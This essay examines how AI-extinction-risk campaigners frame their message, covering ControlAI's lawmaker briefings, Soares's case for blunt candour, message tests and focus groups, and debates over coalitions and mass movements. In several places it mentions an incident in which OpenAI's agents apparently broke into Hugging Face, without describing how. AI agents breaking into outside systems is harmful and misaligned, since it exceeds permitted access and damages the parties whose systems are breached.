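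ControlAI began with no contacts in the British Parliament. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. ControlAI met parliamentarians directly in 126 of them and only their staff in the rest. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords made up 35 per cent, and most of the others sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. At the start, staffers and MPs warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians have now backed one.

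Andrea Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that about half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to support the campaign. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. Ishual (2026) reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he had himself briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers by late November, with over 40 publicly supporting ControlAI's Canadian statement.

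Lawmakers were clearly willing to support a statement that mentions extinction, though some people had said they would avoid the word. But the British statement is milder than ControlAI's position. Its first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, so lawmakers can support it without believing themselves that extinction is likely. The rest warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful AI. The statement does not call for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

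García Martínez also found that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who introduced colleagues and made the campaign look safer to join. Some later supporters therefore signed more because of contacts they trusted than because of the campaign's plain speech.

A commenter on Alfour's essay counted only 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The commenter looked up five of them at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harm that AI chatbots may do to children and vulnerable adults. Alfour replied that he had only meant to show that experts were wrong to call the subject unmentionable, but in the essay he had claimed "strong direct evidence that the straightforward approach works". A more favourable review, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*,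 compared the campaign's recruitment with that of eight others in Britain, including ones by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. It rated further funding as likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from AI. Neither comparison shows how many lawmakers ControlAI would have won with a softer message.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drawn up, though bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). These 70 are better evidence for plain speech than the 112 who supported the statement, because a ban is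 harder to support. But ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, so the government had heard the case when it refused. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), written by the head of a think tank that does similar work, says that most of the people who shape AI policy don't believe the problem exists. Some of them may never have heard the argument, but those who have heard it and rejected it need persuading.

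Candour also cost ControlAI money at first. Alfour says the group began with short campaigns, including one against deepfakes, to start bringing in funding, and focused on extinction only after raising money for that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, accused the deepfakes campaign of exaggerating the problem and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone.

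### How Soares gathered his endorsements

Soares's main evidence is the praise that he and Yudkowsky received for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. Soares describes openly how they collected it:

- They sent unsolicited emails to famous people such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Some media personalities said they did not really endorse books, and many of these offered an interview instead.
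- Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, though some officials praised the book privately.
- They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
- They did well with people they could reach through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Most of this group offered a solid endorsement.

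Soares tried to keep a table of every attempt but lost track, so nobody can calculate an overall rate. Anyone who disliked the book could stay silent. Those who praised it recommended reading it, which is a much weaker endorsement than agreeing with its title.

Soares replies that the endorsements would have surprised him even if he had selected only the best. His reply is fair, because they show that eminent people will endorse a blunt book about extinction, which many of his colleagues had doubted. They don't show that bluntness worked better than caution, because he had no gentler version to send to a similar group. Elected officials, whose votes the movement needs most, were among the groups that mostly declined. A survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard comes closer to testing the message.

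### Two readings of a vetoed bill

Soares and a friend have drawn opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. According to Soares, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and to include rules strong enough to avert it. The first drafts contained only weak enforcement powers, which the legislature removed before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

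The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought this proved the advice wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares thought politicians had never understood that the aim was to prevent extinction. Senator Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance had said that it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. These are reasonable objections to regulating an ordinary industry, and Soares took them as signs that neither man had grasped this aim.

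The veto fits both accounts, as Soares concedes. Choosing between them would require knowing what Newsom would have done with a weaker bill and with a blunter one, but he had only one bill in front of him. Cruz and Vance are also weak evidence for Soares's side, because, as national politicians, they had no say in whether California passed the bill.

A critic in the comments asked who would have moved from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate. Candour therefore involved a trade-off here, and the two sides disagree about whether the law or the debate mattered more. The critic thought even the weak bill would have reduced the danger, while Soares thought it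 had encouraged the false idea that annual reports could deal with the problem.

American campaigners now face a similar choice. Democrats won large majorities in the November 2026 midterms, but not enough seats to override President Trump's veto on their own. Wiblin warns in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that winning the extra votes might mean weakening a bill until it is "not especially useful".

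Cruz and Vance both sounded more worried by September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*. Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." An adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, which fits Alfour's diagnosis. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", Miotti recalls in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

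Even so, this was far from a clean test of candour. Lawmakers had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Coxon had given up his job to speak, which made him more credible than most campaigners. The bill Cruz hoped to advance dealt with nuclear and biological threats from AI, topics much like those Soares considers evasive when people use them to avoid mentioning superintelligence. In November, ethanelasky (2026) noted in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* that most AI bills before Congress were more modest than a pause, and that only one, a proposed ban on superintelligence, was much more ambitious.

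### When the belief is contested, or weaker

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with Soares that people should not seem ashamed of their views, but thought they were wrong to treat a belief as obvious when the audience finds it strange. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and find it harder to ask why anyone would believe it. Shlegeris tries to state his concerns plainly while acknowledging which parts are harder to accept. For example, he presents the idea that AI will matter enormously as easier to believe than the idea that it might try to take people's property.

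Soares agreed that nobody should fake certainty. He objected to people who argue among themselves over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent and then sound unsure of everything in front of a politician, although nearly all of them think the race is reckless. ControlAI's own briefer, García Martínez, is closer to Shlegeris on this point, and advises speakers to be open about how certain they are and to say when a question is outside their expertise, because lawmakers meet confident people all day. Experiments on confidence and credibility are a better guide than either side's anecdotes.

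Speaking with authority can also lead to overstatement. In the same discussion, Soares wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the danger was really small. One reader pointed to the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who had put the chance of doom at around 1 per cent, and another said they had met other educated sceptics. Soares replied that his wording had allowed for exceptions.

People who think catastrophe is less likely would say something different if they spoke plainly. One commenter did not believe that everyone would die, but could say with a clear conscience that the threat was real and that society should do more about it. Another wrote that from "the 25% perspective" it would be dishonest to simply demand that AI development stop, because a badly designed stop could make matters worse. The commenter loosely compared this to Iranian leftists who had confidently called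 for an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. If everyone in the movement followed Soares's advice, the public would hear several different warnings, some much milder than his.

### Candour and overstatement in a book title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known example of this approach, and critics accuse it of exaggeration. Its authors believe what it says, so the book is candid. If they are even roughly right, nothing would matter more, so its alarm is also proportionate.

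It is harder to judge whether the title is true, because nobody can check a prediction about something that hasn't been built yet. The title also omits the book campaign's condition that the builders use anything like current techniques, so it covers more cases than the fuller warning.

The main dispute is about calibration. The words "everyone dies" in a title leave no room for doubt, although Soares's estimate for the next decade is only above 50 per cent. The two are consistent, because governments might prevent anyone from building superintelligence, or it might take longer than a decade to build. But someone who sees only the cover may read it as a forecast that everyone will die, when the authors mean it as a warning.

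Soares's argument for courage can be used to defend blunt titles. An author who expects disaster on the present course would misinform readers about his views if he put "might" in the title to seem reasonable. Soares adds that even people who expect humanity to change course in time should say bluntly where the present course leads.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that one would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence that everyone will die, and that this one isn't. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. A commenter on a copy of their essay objected that they were wrong to accept only empirical evidence. The objection is fair, since nobody can observe what superintelligence does before it exists. But an argument from theory and analogy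 is more likely to contain an unnoticed mistake, which is a reason to be less certain of its conclusion.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called figures such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction "extremely misleading to the public" because they are gut feelings that sound like measurements, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Still, a speaker who says "10 per cent, and that is a guess" tells listeners how unsure she is, which the title does not do.

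The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is therefore candid but probably overconfident. A campaigner who puts the risk at one in four cannot honestly repeat it. She would have to say that if anyone builds it, there is a 25 per cent chance that everyone dies, which is still frightening but harder to use as a slogan.

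## The case for leading with everyday harms, and what message tests show

Alex McCoy and John Sherman think campaigners should begin with everyday harms, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children and unaccountable companies, rather than with extinction. Other campaigners can disagree about how bluntly to warn of extinction and still agree that it should be the message. Several message tests seem to support starting with everyday harms, though less firmly than campaigners often suppose.

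### Allies and side roads

McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for Humans First, told Transformer in the spring of 2026 that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence through persuasion alone. He argued that it has to ally itself with groups that have power of their own, and that the people AI is already hurting will fight hardest. He said Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the groups that are organised when it does will shape the result.

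He also said that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He was slightly too pessimistic, since the San Francisco march that July drew a few hundred, though that is a small turnout by the standards of a large trade union.

McCoy calls concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms". The disease, he says, is "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", and people who warn of extinction have been fighting it from another side. This framing lets the two camps work together, but it changes the warning. In Soares's account, the danger comes from building a machine that nobody can control, which a strictly regulated company with a modest chief executive could also do. Supporters who accept McCoy's version might be satisfied once AI companies answer to the public, even if the companies keep building.

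Sherman keeps the two dangers apart, saying openly that extinction is his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at his office, and a data centre is going up behind the local school. Nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest child wants to drop out of college and work in construction. A campaigner could start a conversation with any of them. The plan works only if people who join because of a data centre later come to care about extinction, or at least support laws that make it less likely.

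### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to put this strategy on a scientific footing. The first two work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause extinction, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They think most people respond differently, for three reasons:

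- Reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will soon improve itself faster and faster feels unreal.
- People engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They do have search data, which they also call limited. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In August 2025 the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had talked at length with a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

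They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although it depicted a catastrophe that had never happened on that scale. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but the film also gave its audience two hours with characters they could care about, and a campaign about AI could do the same.

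### A contest between eighteen messages

To compare themes, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

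Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of the four and falls when they pick it as the worst. The method avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people give high marks to everything.

Messages about jobs ranked first. All three messages about children also did well, whereas scores within other themes varied more. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People tended to reject messages about inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that it came last "across all demographics", but in their results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

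The test has four weaknesses as a guide for campaigners:

- It measures rank, not strength. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to finish last even if all six would move people to act.
- Respondents had to judge what would make them act, and people are often wrong about that.
- Three sentences are a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. A single message about an AI therapist pulled the mental health theme well below zero, and without it the theme's average would have been about zero. Other sentences about extinction might also have done better.
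- Fieldwork took place before the alarm of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that extinction had entered mainstream conversation, although Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres for much longer.

People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Campaigners who lead with jobs will find people who listen, but still have to persuade those people that a law could help.

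### How many people worry about extinction

Surveys find more concern about extinction when people can say how worried they are about it than when they have to choose between worries. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for its report *On the Razor's Edge*. Campaigners often cite its finding that the public puts existential risk last among its worries about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on the same survey, report that 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. They also say that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60 per cent are concerned about losing control of AI. By that measure, about as many people worry about loss of control as about jobs, though most also think a catastrophe is unlikely.

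A movement also needs activists more than it needs the average respondent. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes to find those that worried about AI and were likely to take part in civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two groups, one of which is the "World Guardians". Its members vote regularly, sign petitions and feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. They are nearly twice as likely as other people to worry about AI making life harder for future generations. Jobs may therefore be a poor theme for this group even if they are the best one for the public as a whole. However, Seismic is an advocacy group, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

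Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used a stronger design in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk.

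According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people worried much more about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction. Headlines about extinction raised fear of extinction but did not reduce worry about present harms. The rise in fear is evidence against the idea that people simply shut out news of their own death, though a headline is a mild reminder of death.

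Critics of the movement have often claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* defends the finding by pointing out that Hoes dismissed extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced it, so any bias on her part would have favored finding a distraction effect. But the experiments measured concern immediately after people read headlines, which is a brief exposure. They do not establish that talking about jobs leads people to worry about extinction, as Sherman's plan requires.

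Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and 26 per cent disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample, in which 31 per cent disagreed, and grouped the reasons they wrote down. The most common reason, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23 per cent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Only 3 per cent called the idea science fiction, a reaction that campaigners often fear.

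The statement invites the first objection by placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* warns that comparing AI with other threats may provoke a backlash, and adds that people who reject the comparison might still support action on AI. It acknowledges that its method is limited because people may invent reasons afterwards for a reaction they cannot explain. The answers still suggest that many of these people needed a reason to think about AI now, and everyday harms can provide one.

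### Putting present harms first

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a script that uses everyday harms as an opening and then goes on to extinction. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages they like. Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July, and again in August. It recommends telling the story in this order:

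1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy and a feeling that AI is dehumanising.
2. Emerging problems, illustrated by OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself.
4. Government action, including official tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch".

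In the July script, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. PauseAI's guide for speakers relies on the same kind of evidence, so its volunteers may need different evidence for conservative listeners. In August Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future dangers they would otherwise have dismissed as scaremongering began to seem plausible. They brought up *2001*, *Terminator* and other films, perhaps because of the new script's concession that the subject sounded like Hollywood.

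Engagious had expected that it would need to discuss present harms first to earn people's trust before raising catastrophe. Its summary mentions no script that began with catastrophe, so whether that order works better is still a guess. The Hugging Face story probably helped, but Engagious also changed other passages between the two rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber. The summary doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. Focus groups are usually too small to support conclusions about the public.

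Participants in the July groups also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but accepted particular measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

### Why a longer message may work better

An argument that loses to others when stated in one sentence may win when someone has time to explain it. Nearly everyone understands why losing a job would be bad, but few people can see from a single line why a chatbot's successors might kill them, so comparing short messages puts the theme that needs more explanation at a disadvantage. Three small studies gave people more to read or hear.

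Noah Wilson, who was planning a career in public outreach on AI, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. One covered expert opinion, one described the tendency of AI systems to interpret goals too literally, one used the analogy of a rich eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company, and one told a story about humans gradually losing control. After reading for about three minutes, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and about 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. The story scored highest, but the differences between texts were small enough to be due to chance.

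Wilson's pilot could not establish his conclusion that outreach clearly works. He had no control group and did not ask participants for their views before they read the text. Afterwards he asked how it had changed their minds, which is a leading question. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether human-sounding descriptions of AI change opinions. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned American participants to different reading packets and surveyed them before and after. Of the 815 people they analysed, 97 had read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. The packet changed their views of AI substantially. Among the other participants, describing AI in human terms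 made little or no difference.

Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday packet only to check that their method could detect a change. The packet mixed extinction with other large harms, and they tested readers immediately, so the study doesn't show which passages had an effect or whether it lasted. But the result suggests that a campaigner's subject matters more than whether she writes that AI "thinks" or "processes".

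In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard that lasted far longer than any of these texts took to read. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and then took questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 who completed a survey both before and afterwards. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

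The survey is weak evidence that the talk would persuade the public. People who go to an evening lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and these attendees already put the risk at about 50% before the talk. The survey had no control group. Some may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, who then helped write up the results.

Even if the talk was persuasive, it may not have made the audience better calibrated. By the end, people who had known less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who had known more, which was not the case at the start. Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. An hour with one speaker is weak grounds for such a rise in confidence, even if the newcomers'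 estimates turn out to be closer to the truth.

Together, the three studies make it plausible that explanation helps the extinction message, but none of them compared that message with an equally long one about jobs. To find out which works better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one message, the other, or neither, and follow them for several weeks.

### When concern does not lead to action

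They would also have to measure what people do, because all these tests relied on what people said. A worried person may do nothing because other problems seem more urgent, she sees no action worth taking or, as the focus groups on jobs suggest, she treats the problem as hers alone. In David Shor's poll, many voters thought AI could threaten humanity but gave the issue little importance.

In the July focus groups, the gap was the opposite one, as people backed safety policies without fearing catastrophe. Raising concern, winning active supporters and winning support for a policy are therefore separate goals, and a message can achieve one without another. Campaigners need to decide which they want before they choose a test, so that a group that wants people to march measures turnout and a group that wants a law asks whether people support it.

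Researchers have begun to study political action more directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a petition or an organisation with a chatbot. In one experiment, some chatbots tried to stir moral outrage with vivid images, some asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, and others offered facts and expert findings. Campaigners would learn more from a similar experiment that compared messages about extinction and lost jobs by the real signatures each produced than from another ranking of slogans.

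### True statements about jobs and children

Claims about everyday harms can be wrong, even though a speaker can point to cases that have already happened. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that many people overestimate the environmental damage done by data centres, and that some businesses blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. Ng runs an AI education company and wants faster AI development, so he has a stake in the matter. Trippenbach and colleagues cite early studies that found AI hurts entry-level employment, but also a German study covering 2000 to 2020 that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health. A speaker can honestly say that some young workers may be losing out, but not yet that AI is destroying work in general.

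It is harder to convey accurately how common such harms are. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories like Adam Raine's partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that this leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, but consider the stories useful for making AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice can report every detail of the boy's death correctly and still expect her audience to overestimate the danger. She could avoid that, without making the story any less terrible, by saying how rare such cases are or that nobody knows.

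The strategy can also lack candour. Trippenbach and colleagues state their fear of extinction in a paper aimed at other campaigners, which a mother who sees an advertisement about chatbots and teenagers will probably never read. If she signs a petition, she may believe she is joining people whose main worry is her child. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs systematic regulation, which links the harms to regulation but doesn't tell her why the campaigners want it.

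McCoy has less to disclose than Sherman. If he thinks unaccountable companies are the real problem, he can talk only about jobs and surveillance and still give his actual reasons. Someone who shares Sherman's fear of extinction would mislead people by giving the same speech without mentioning it. Sherman told a reporter that he uses other issues to lead people to that fear, and he would have to tell his audience in Ohio too to avoid misleading them.

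### The charge that campaigners shop for messages

Ng made his complaint about candour in March 2026. He says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cites a large study by a British group he does not name, which he says found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, that warfare and the environment worked better, and that lost jobs and harm to children moved people to act. He expected a flood of messages on those subjects. He judges critics partly by whether they hold a consistent position or promote whatever concern currently sways the public.

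The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had made a similar charge against the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, she said they tested wording on different audiences and found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

A group can test its messages honestly. A hospital tests its leaflets to find out whether patients understand them, and a campaign that never tests anything may confuse people for years. It also does not matter much if a group says "dangerous" to one audience and "superintelligent" to another, as long as it thinks the systems are both. Ng's objection has force when a group uses test results to decide what it claims to care about. If a group took up warfare as an issue because it polled well and would drop it if it polled badly, its supporters would be right to feel used.

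Ng's consistency test is useful, but it can be unfair to a coalition. Parents, artists and AI researchers may each have held their own worry for years, yet to outsiders their joint campaign will look like one organisation trying out different arguments. Ng was also too quick to say that his community had "beat back" the extinction argument. Six months later it was a mainstream subject, more because of events than because of any campaigner's survey.

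### Tailoring a warning to conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who wants to make AI developers outcasts, tailored his talk heavily to his audience at the 2025 National Conservatism conference in Washington. He said superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction and put its probability well above 50 per cent. But he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived, because many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he brings up extinction.

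Miller's talk was fairly candid. He is a conservative himself, and he began with his gravest fear. He later posted the full text on a forum where many readers were likely to disagree with his politics, which let others check whether it contradicted what he said elsewhere. A liberal campaigner who used the same speech to win over Republicans would be pretending to hold values she did not have.

Miller's talk does worse on calibration. He told his audience, without hedging, that superintelligence would leave every human permanently unemployed within a few decades. He also claimed that the more people know about AI, the higher they generally put the chance of doom. A reader who welcomed the talk asked for evidence, since many people who build AI know a great deal about it and are less worried. Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. The reader replied that people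 who are already worried are more likely to study those subjects, so their views can't prove that knowledge causes alarm. The Harvard survey was small, but it did not support Miller's claim either. Before the talk, people who had read more about the danger did not give higher estimates.

Tailoring a message to one audience can also drive away other allies. Speaking to opponents of immigration, Miller compared AI systems with immigrants who would not assimilate and would take people's jobs. He also warned that AI tutors would teach children "Bay Area leftist" values. Such remarks may have pleased his audience, but they would make it harder to work with immigrants' groups, unions or liberal parents, who could read them online. The Engagious groups suggest that he may not have needed such remarks, because the same basic story worked with conservatives and liberals, though they differed on details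 such as how much they worried about China.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Joseph Miller's case for open coalitions is also a reply to Ng, since people may support the same law for different reasons as long as nobody hides theirs. A campaigner might tell a meeting of parents: "I do this work because I think AI could kill everyone. You may be here because your son talks to a chatbot all night. We both want independent tests before these systems go on sale." The parents then know what she wants and why, and can decide whether to help.

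This honesty probably loses campaigners less support than they fear. Hoes and Gilardi found that mentioning extinction did not make people care less about present harms, and Engagious put both into one script without losing its audience. Nobody has tested how parents respond when a speaker admits that their children's safety is not her chief concern, and some might well leave.

People can campaign together without sharing reasons only where the policies they want overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues think that anger about suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They warn that it could instead lead to parental controls or age limits, which would calm the public and do little about more powerful systems. A parent who wanted an age limit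 would then be satisfied, but a campaigner who wants a worldwide pause would still need her support, and would have to make the case about extinction that he had put off by leading with everyday harms.

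## The case against a mass movement, and what growth does to a message

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a popular movement would fill up with people who dislike AI for their own reasons, and that AI safety advocates would lose control of it. In September 2025 he published *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which urged funders and policy groups to keep away from any attempt to create one.

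### How Leicht expects a movement to go wrong

Warnings about losing control of AI have reached magazine covers, but no political platform has formed around them. Leicht infers that a movement large enough to matter would have to draw on worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology in general. It would need a simple message to hold such a mixed group together.

Useful AI policy is complicated and keeps changing. Leicht mentions rules that apply to any system whose developer used more than about 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Such thresholds made sense while a system's abilities depended mainly on training. Developers now also get better results by letting a system calculate for longer before it answers, so a movement formed around the old threshold would be asking for the wrong thing. Experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but people who have marched for it may see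 the change as a betrayal. The requests that seem useful for now, such as whistleblower protection, are too modest to draw a crowd.

Supporters would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether seat belts have helped, then move on to speed limits, but supporters of safe AI can't directly observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Some apparent victories could make matters worse. If a law kept the strongest AI systems off the market, companies might keep building and using them internally, where outsiders could not see them.

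Leicht thinks all this would make it easy for other causes to take over the movement. Members would find clearer demands and quicker results in opposing big companies, or in campaigning on discrimination and the environment, than in AI safety. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

He also thinks AI safety would lose two things it already has. One is public support that looks spontaneous. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and Leicht believes this happened because the anger against the ban seemed to come from ordinary voters. If senators had learned that AI safety donors had organised the anger, they could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign passed off as a grassroots one. In his account, 5,000 votes matter to a politician mainly as a sign of a wider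 mood, and they are a poor sign of it if a campaign recruited the voters.

A mass movement could also damage the reputation of experts. Most people know little about AI safety, so they would judge it by whoever was most visible. Opponents would blame policy researchers for anything a protester did, and could easily link the two groups by pointing to their shared donors.

Leicht's argument about astroturfing is weaker than he suggests. Few people join any cause until someone they know asks them, so organisers recruited most supporters of most movements, and those supporters can still be sincere. But he is right that opponents can use the accusation even when it is unfair, and he reports that senior officials already track who funds AI safety groups.

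Leicht recommends replacing a movement with narrow organisations that speak for one group about one issue, such as artists on copyright or workers on automation. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with laws against sexual images of children. Opponents would find it harder to link such groups to AI safety because they are not recognisably about it, but Leicht says they would still provide "cloud cover and political muscle". This approach is a virtue only if the groups are what they seem. If AI safety donors chose and funded them mainly for their usefulness against extinction risk, without saying so, the arrangement would be less candid than a march under a banner about superintelligence, and it would be the kind of manufactured support that Leicht warns against.

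### Replies from people who want a movement

In reply, John Sherman asked how Leicht dared to suggest that parents should have no say in a danger to their children, and what mass movement had ever succeeded without the masses. Leicht answered that he objected to organisations building public involvement as a strategy, not to people getting involved. He added that if the public was as ready as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build anything. That conclusion was too hasty, because people can care about a danger and still not know where to go or whom to join.

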